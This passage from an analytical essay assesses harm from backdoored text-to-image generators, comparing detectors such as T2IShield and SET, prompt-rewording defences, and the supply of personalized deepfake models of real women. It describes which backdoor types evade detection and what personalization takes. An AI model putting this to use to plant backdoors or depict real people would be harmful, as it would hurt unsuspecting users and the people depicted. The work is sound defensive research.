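In the example $R$ is 5. Sampling error in the match rate matters fairly little, since the interval of 53 to 76 per cent found earlier gives break-even ratios from 8.5 down to 6.3. Reach matters much more. The break-even ratio would be about 2.5 if the class backdoor produced only twice as many images ($R = 2$), and about 30 if it produced twenty times as many ($R = 20$).

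Many people would say that a sexual image of a real woman is more than seven times as harmful as one of an invented woman, because the real woman suffers as well as the user. They might not say the same of a violent scene that shows a famous actor instead of a stranger.

### When adding up images misleads

The formula adds the same average harm for every image. That is reasonable for the shock of seeing an unwanted explicit picture, which is no milder when other users have seen one too. It is also reasonable for the work of a victim who must ask a platform to remove a hundred different pictures.

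Damage to a reputation often comes mostly from one picture that spreads widely. Suppose each recognisable picture of a politician taking a bribe has a 1 per cent chance of spreading, and that once one has spread, further pictures add nothing. If $D$ is the damage from that one picture, $p$ its chance of spreading and $n$ the number of pictures, the expected harm is

$$D\,\big[1-(1-p)^n\big].$$

The expected damage is 69 per cent of $D$ with 117 pictures and 99.7 per cent with 585. Under these assumptions, 585 pictures are only about 1.4 times as harmful as 117. Simple addition would make them five times as harmful, and would put the damage from 117 pictures at 1.17 times $D$, which is more than can occur. The class backdoor's longer life is therefore worth less to an attacker who needs only one successful picture.

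A few very damaging images also make the average harm per image hard to estimate. If one image in a thousand does nearly all the damage, an assessor who examines 100 images has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none of the very damaging ones.

Demographic skew can cause the opposite error. One picture of a doctor probably won't change anyone's idea of doctors, but hundreds might, so an estimate based on the effect of one picture would be too low.

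Adding up the harms also hides who bears them. The class backdoor in the example upsets up to 900 users a little, while the instance backdoor upsets fewer users but may seriously harm one woman. Whether many small harms outweigh one large one is a moral question that counting can't settle. An assessor can at least report separate figures for the harm to users and the harm to the person shown.

### Estimating how many prompts contain the trigger

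Download counts give a rough idea of reach. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined 34,439 models on Civitai, a site where people share customised image generators. Together the models had about 14.9 million downloads, an average of roughly 430 each. The hundred most popular averaged about 14,300. The base version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models.

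A backdoor in a typical add-on might therefore reach a few hundred people, while one in a widely used base model could reach millions. Download counts don't measure the number of prompts, however, because some people never run what they download, and others run it thousands of times or offer it to the public through a website.

The share of prompts that contain the trigger is just as variable. The 1 per cent in the example suits a common word or phrase. If "doctor" and "reading" appeared together as rarely in prompts as in the web captions that Naseh and colleagues searched, an average of only 0.2 in every 100,000 prompts would contain both, and that backdoor would probably never activate by accident. An assessor who knows the trigger can estimate the share by searching a collection of real prompts. The share among ordinary prompts doesn't matter if the attacker types the trigger deliberately.

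### How users discover a backdoor

Suppose that users' complaints are the only thing that can end a backdoor, and that each successful image has a probability $r$ of leading someone to identify and stop it. On average, $1/r$ successful images will appear before that happens, so

$$N\,q\,a=\frac{1}{r}.$$

The frequency of the trigger no longer affects the number of harmful images. A rare trigger makes the backdoor last longer, but each image still carries the same chance of exposing it. In the invented example, the class backdoor's 900 images correspond to an exposure chance of about 0.11 per cent per image, and the instance backdoor's 180 to about 0.56 per cent. Under this assumption, total harm depends on the average harm of an image divided by its chance of exposing the backdoor. A horrifying image does more harm but is also more likely to make someone complain.

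The assumption does not hold if people stop using the model before anyone complains, or if the model can be downloaded. Copies on people's own computers keep working after a website withdraws the model.

A fixed image that ignores the prompt is the easiest target for users to notice. Someone who asks for a car, a garden and a birthday cake and gets the same cartoon cat each time knows that something is wrong. A class backdoor that draws a cat instead of a dog can look like an ordinary mistake, since generators often misread prompts. A backdoor that inserts a specific instance, such as one particular Chow Chow, falls somewhere between the two, because the dog could pass for a mistake in one road scene but looks deliberate when it appears in five.

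Detection depends on how well the image fits the prompt as well as on how specific the attacker's control is. A McDonald's logo on a burger may go unnoticed even though the brand is specific. A violent scene would be conspicuous in response to a prompt about a garden, whoever is in it. Detection also depends on how many cases a person learns about. Someone who types the trigger once has no other images to compare the result with, while a website operator may receive complaints from many users about the same face.

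### What T2IShield detects

Programs can also look for triggered prompts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *T2IShield* using cross-attention maps, which normally show each word influencing its own part of the picture. In the backdoored models they examined, the trigger made the maps of all the words look alike. They suggest this happens because the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce its own content.

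The simpler of T2IShield's two versions measures how much the maps differ:

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|M^{(i)}-\bar M\big\|.$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, $M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$, $\bar M$ is the average map, and the double bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences. The program flags a prompt if $F$ is below 2.5. The other version uses the maps' covariance, which measures how they vary together, and learns from examples to separate clean prompts from triggered ones.

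The tests used 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, with triggers and targets that hadn't appeared in the training examples. Recall is the share of triggered prompts that the program flagged. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contained a trigger.

| Attack and target | Simple version: recall, precision | Covariance version: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, a new description for the whole picture | 97.8%, 92.5% | 85.8%, 96.6% |
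| VillanDiffusion, one fixed picture | 95.8%, 66.1% | 95.0%, 80.2% |

Both attacks discard most of what the user asked for. One targets a specific picture and the other a description, which can produce many different pictures, but T2IShield detected most triggered prompts in both cases. This suggests that detection depends on how much of the prompt the attack overrides rather than on how specific its target is.

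Other researchers' observations support that explanation. Lin and colleagues saw the maps become alike when VillanDiffusion produced its fixed picture, but each word kept a distinct map when EvilEdit replaced a dog with a cat. They suggest that replacing one object hardly disturbs the rest of the description. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, didn't see the maps become alike either when Textual Inversion made "beautiful car" produce a Chow Chow. They conclude that T2IShield is unlikely to detect Textual Inversion, which matters here because that is the attack designed to produce a particular individual.

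#### False alarms when triggers are rare

Half of the test prompts contained a trigger, so precision would be lower in ordinary use, where triggers are rarer. Assuming the prompts for each attack were also split evenly, the covariance version wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of clean prompts in the Rickrolling test and about 23 per cent in the VillanDiffusion test.

At those rates, if 1,000 out of 100,000 prompts contained the trigger, the program would flag 950 triggered prompts and about 23,200 clean ones against the fixed-picture attack, so only one flag in 25 would be correct. Against Rickrolling, it would flag 858 triggered prompts and about 3,000 clean ones, so roughly one flag in five would be correct.

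T2IShield then checks each flagged prompt by splitting it in half, generating a picture from each half and keeping the half whose picture resembles the one from the full prompt. It repeats this until one token remains, and treats the flag as a false alarm if neither half produces a similar picture. Wang and colleagues found that this search took about 39 seconds per prompt on one graphics card, compared with 14 seconds to generate a picture. Checking all 24,000 or so flagged prompts in the fixed-picture example would take about 11 days. That is practical for a company, since generating the 100,000 pictures would take 16 days on the same card, but few private users would do it.

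The search compares whole pictures, which suits a target that fills the picture. Wang and colleagues tested it only against Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, so it is less clear how well the search would match the same cat in two different scenes.

#### Repairing the model

Once T2IShield has found a trigger, the operator can disable it by editing the model. With the better of two editing methods, Wang and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate for 16 triggers from 97 to 1 per cent, and the repaired model's pictures looked much like normal ones.

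Lin and colleagues got a very different result when they applied T2IShield's repair to five object-replacement attacks. All five attacks' success rates fell to zero, but so did the models' accuracy on clean prompts. The way they applied the repair may have caused this damage, since the original tests didn't show it. A success rate of zero is therefore useful evidence that a repair worked only if the assessor also checks ordinary prompts.

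Triggers in the starting noise look easier to detect. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a program called TERD caught all the triggered noise from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion and raised no false alarms. All three attacks had one fixed picture as their target, so the tests can't show whether a class target would change the result.

### What cross-attention scaling detects

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, looked for a signal that might survive when the attention maps still look normal. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor and measures how much the result changes. If $S$ contains the scores that link parts of the picture to words, and $V$ contains the information that the words supply, the scaled response is

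$$R^{\lambda}=\operatorname{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V.$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the ordinary response, a larger value gives the highest-scoring words more influence, and a smaller value spreads the influence more evenly. SET records the mean squared difference between $R^\lambda$ and the ordinary response for five values of $\lambda$, from 0.2 to 20, in several layers of the denoiser during the first five steps. It learns the usual pattern of these differences from 1,000 clean prompts, then flags any prompt whose pattern is too far from it. The operator needs access to the model's internal calculations but doesn't need examples of triggered prompts.

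Li and colleagues report results for each attack but not for each type of target. AUROC, one of their measures, is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50 per cent for both AUROC and accuracy.

| Attack | T2IShield, covariance version: AUROC | SET: AUROC | SET: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
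| Rickrolling | 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.1% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 45.0% | 83.4% | 65.1% |
| IBA | 5.5% | 92.9% | 64.9% |

EvilEdit is the clearest case of object replacement in this test, since its trigger works only in prompts about a cat. SET had its lowest AUROC on EvilEdit, and T2IShield did no better than guessing. On IBA, an attack designed to leave few traces, T2IShield's AUROC was 5.5 per cent. It almost always gave the clean prompt a higher suspicion score than the triggered one, so its scores separated the two well but in the wrong direction.

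BadT2I can add a patch, change a style or replace an object. Li and colleagues probably tested the patch or style version, because they inserted the trigger into randomly chosen prompts and the object version needs a particular object in the prompt. If so, detectors can catch some targets that leave most of the scene intact, so how much of the prompt the image still follows can't fully explain what they miss.

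The EvilEdit result may overstate how well SET detects backdoors. All 500 triggered prompts mentioned a cat, while the 500 clean prompts were a random sample of captions. A detector could have gained part of its score by responding to the word "cat" rather than the trigger. A fairer test would compare "beautiful cat" with "cat" in otherwise identical prompts.

SET's results also change sharply with its settings. The average AUROC was 95.1 per cent with 1,000 clean prompts for training, but 61.8 with 800, 44.5 with 1,200 and 70.1 with 1,500. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to greater variety among the clean prompts, but that doesn't explain why 1,500 worked better than 1,200. They may have chosen settings that happened to suit these five attacks, and an operator with a different model can't count on the same performance.

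None of these tests isolates the effect of specificity, because the attacks also differ in their triggers and in which part of the model they change. To isolate it, researchers would need to plant two backdoors with the same method and trigger, one that makes the generator produce any cat and one that makes it produce a particular cat, then run the same detector on both.

UFID, another detector in Li and colleagues' comparison, does roughly what an attentive user might do. It makes small changes to a prompt and checks whether the pictures remain unusually similar. Its AUROC was 99.9 per cent for VillanDiffusion, which produces a fixed picture, and 49 per cent for EvilEdit, as one would expect if only VillanDiffusion's picture stayed the same when the prompt changed. But it was only 37.4 per cent for Rickrolling, which also tends to repeat a scene. Perhaps the small changes disabled the trigger.

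### Changing the prompt's wording

Chew and colleagues tried to prevent backdoors from activating rather than detect them. Their program alters every prompt before it reaches the text encoder. It replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, swaps some words for synonyms or translations, and adds small misspellings. A backdoored generator that had been drawing a Chow Chow drew a car after the program changed "beautiful car" to "beautful car".

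Lin and colleagues tested the same approach independently. The table gives the attack success rate before and after rewording.

| Attack | Target | Chew and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Whole description | 100% to 0% | 96.8% to 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed picture | 99% to 28%; 100% to 30% | Not measured as a rate |
| Textual Inversion | A Chow Chow (Chew); a cat (Lin) | 100% to 0% | 88.7% to 40% |
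| EvilEdit | A cat | Not tested | 61.1% to 45% |
| BadT2I | A cat | Not tested | 40.3% to 83.3% |

Chew and colleagues used CLIP to check only the class of the picture. That is enough in this case, though not usually, because a picture without a dog can't show the intended dog. Their result is the best evidence that a simple precaution can stop an instance backdoor, but it covers only one dog and two triggers.

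The contradictory results for Rickrolling probably come from a difference in method. Lin and colleagues report changing the prompts only by replacing words with synonyms, so the look-alike character used as the trigger would have stayed in place. That difference doesn't explain why BadT2I succeeded twice as often after rewording.

The two groups also disagree about how rewording prompts affects ordinary pictures. For VillanDiffusion, Chew and colleagues report that it improved FID from about 29 to 23 for one trigger and from 39 to 26 for another. Lin and colleagues report that it made FID worse by 110 points. Even a good FID doesn't prove that each picture still matches its prompt. For example, if "white cat" is reworded as "white gato", the picture may change.

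In the harm estimate, rewording prompts lowers the success rate $a$, while a detector that leads the operator to withdraw the model lowers the number of prompts $N$. Rewording alone doesn't reveal the backdoor. If it stops 70 per cent of a fixed picture's appearances, users will see the picture less often and may take longer to complain, so the total number of harmful images may fall by less than 70 per cent.

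### What the attacker could do without a backdoor

Some of the estimated harm would occur even without the backdoor, and the assessor should subtract it. How much to subtract depends mainly on whether the attacker wants the picture itself or wants an unsuspecting user to produce it.

#### An attacker who only wants the picture

An attacker who wants a picture of a particular person can openly use personalization instead of a backdoor. Hawkins and colleagues found tutorials for doing this with about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which can fit in a home computer. Most people who shared these personalized models used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original generator unchanged.

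Often the attacker can use a model that someone else has already trained. The 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai were all tagged "Celebrity", which creators used almost exclusively for realistic images of identifiable people. The monthly number of new ones reached almost 2,400 in December 2024, the last month in the audit. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a smaller set of Stable Diffusion and Flux models by hand and found just over 2,000 that targeted real people, 96 per cent of whom were women.

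The people shown weren't all famous. More than 1,000 of the Civitai models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one of the women had fewer than 10,000 followers there. An attacker could therefore use this method against private citizens too, but may have to train the model themselves.

The audit measured the supply of models but not how people used them. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and inferred the creators' intentions from the models' names, tags and descriptions. About 14.5 per cent of the Celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent were tagged "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to avoid explicit labels.

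According to *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025. Two months later, people on 4chan, an anonymous message board, began to mention such models and related tools more often, and the increase lasted through August. The paper suggests that some of the sharing may have moved there. The timing fits, but a brief increase on one forum is weak evidence for this.

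A later count shows that models remained available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) collected 4,216 working links to models from 4chan. The publishers of 1,451 of these models described them as suitable for sexual or other explicit content, and 864 of those, about 60 per cent, were LoRAs for a particular person. This count covers a different site from the Civitai figure and is based on links that users had posted in discussions, so comparing the two can't show whether the total supply has grown or shrunk.

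Estimates for a single site can also differ widely. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites a news report whose headline gives a figure of 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face, where Hawkins and colleagues had labelled only 197. Their search covered only models with "Stable Diffusion" or "Flux" in the title and excluded those with few downloads, so it would have missed many others.

An attacker with access to such models hardly needs a backdoor to make the picture. A backdoor may still help someone who needs the picture to come from a particular company's generator, like the copyright owner in SilentBadDiffusion.

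#### An attacker who wants someone else to produce it

Openly shared models don't give an attacker control over what other people see when they ask an image generator for a car. The attacker could post a picture online or send it to people, but the recipients could avoid the site or block the sender. With a backdoor, the picture comes from a tool that users trust, and they may blame the tool's maker. Nearly all of the harm to these users is therefore additional to what the attacker could have caused without the backdoor.

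If an attacker wants to humiliate the person in a picture, posting it to her colleagues would usually work better than waiting for a stranger to type a trigger. Some of the harm to her would therefore occur without the backdoor. Subtracting that harm can lower the estimate of harm attributed to the backdoor more for recognisable images than for generic ones.

This can reverse the result of the invented example. Suppose a generic image does one unit of harm, all to the user, and a recognisable image does ten, nine of them to the person shown. The instance backdoor then does 1,233 units of harm and the class backdoor does 900. If two-thirds of the harm to the person shown would have happened anyway, each recognisable image adds only four units, and the instance backdoor's total falls to 531, below the class backdoor's 900.

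The assessor should estimate what the attacker would probably have done without the backdoor. The supply of models shows only what was possible, so the assessor shouldn't assume too readily that the attacker would have used another method. Posting a picture takes effort and may reveal who did it, whereas a backdoor spreads the picture through strangers who don't know the attacker. Some attackers may also have no particular victim in mind.

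### Evidence about real attacks

In all these tests of detection and rewording, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The results show what detectors do when a backdoor is present, but they can't show how often anyone plants one in a model that the public uses.

The audits of shared models can't supply that figure either. Hawkins and colleagues read the models' names and descriptions but didn't run the models, so they couldn't have found behaviour that appears only with a trigger. The models they counted also advertised whom they depicted, whereas a backdoor's target is hidden.

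A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Users may mistake a replaced object for an ordinary error, and the detector T2IShield did no better than guessing when the EvilEdit attack replaced an object. A lack of complaints is stronger evidence against a fixed-image backdoor with a common trigger, since many users would have seen the same unrelated picture.

The formula gives the expected harm if the model contains the backdoor. If the backdoor is only suspected, the assessor must multiply this figure by the probability that it is there. That probability has to come from evidence about the model itself, such as who published it, whether its files match the original developer's, and how it behaves in tests.
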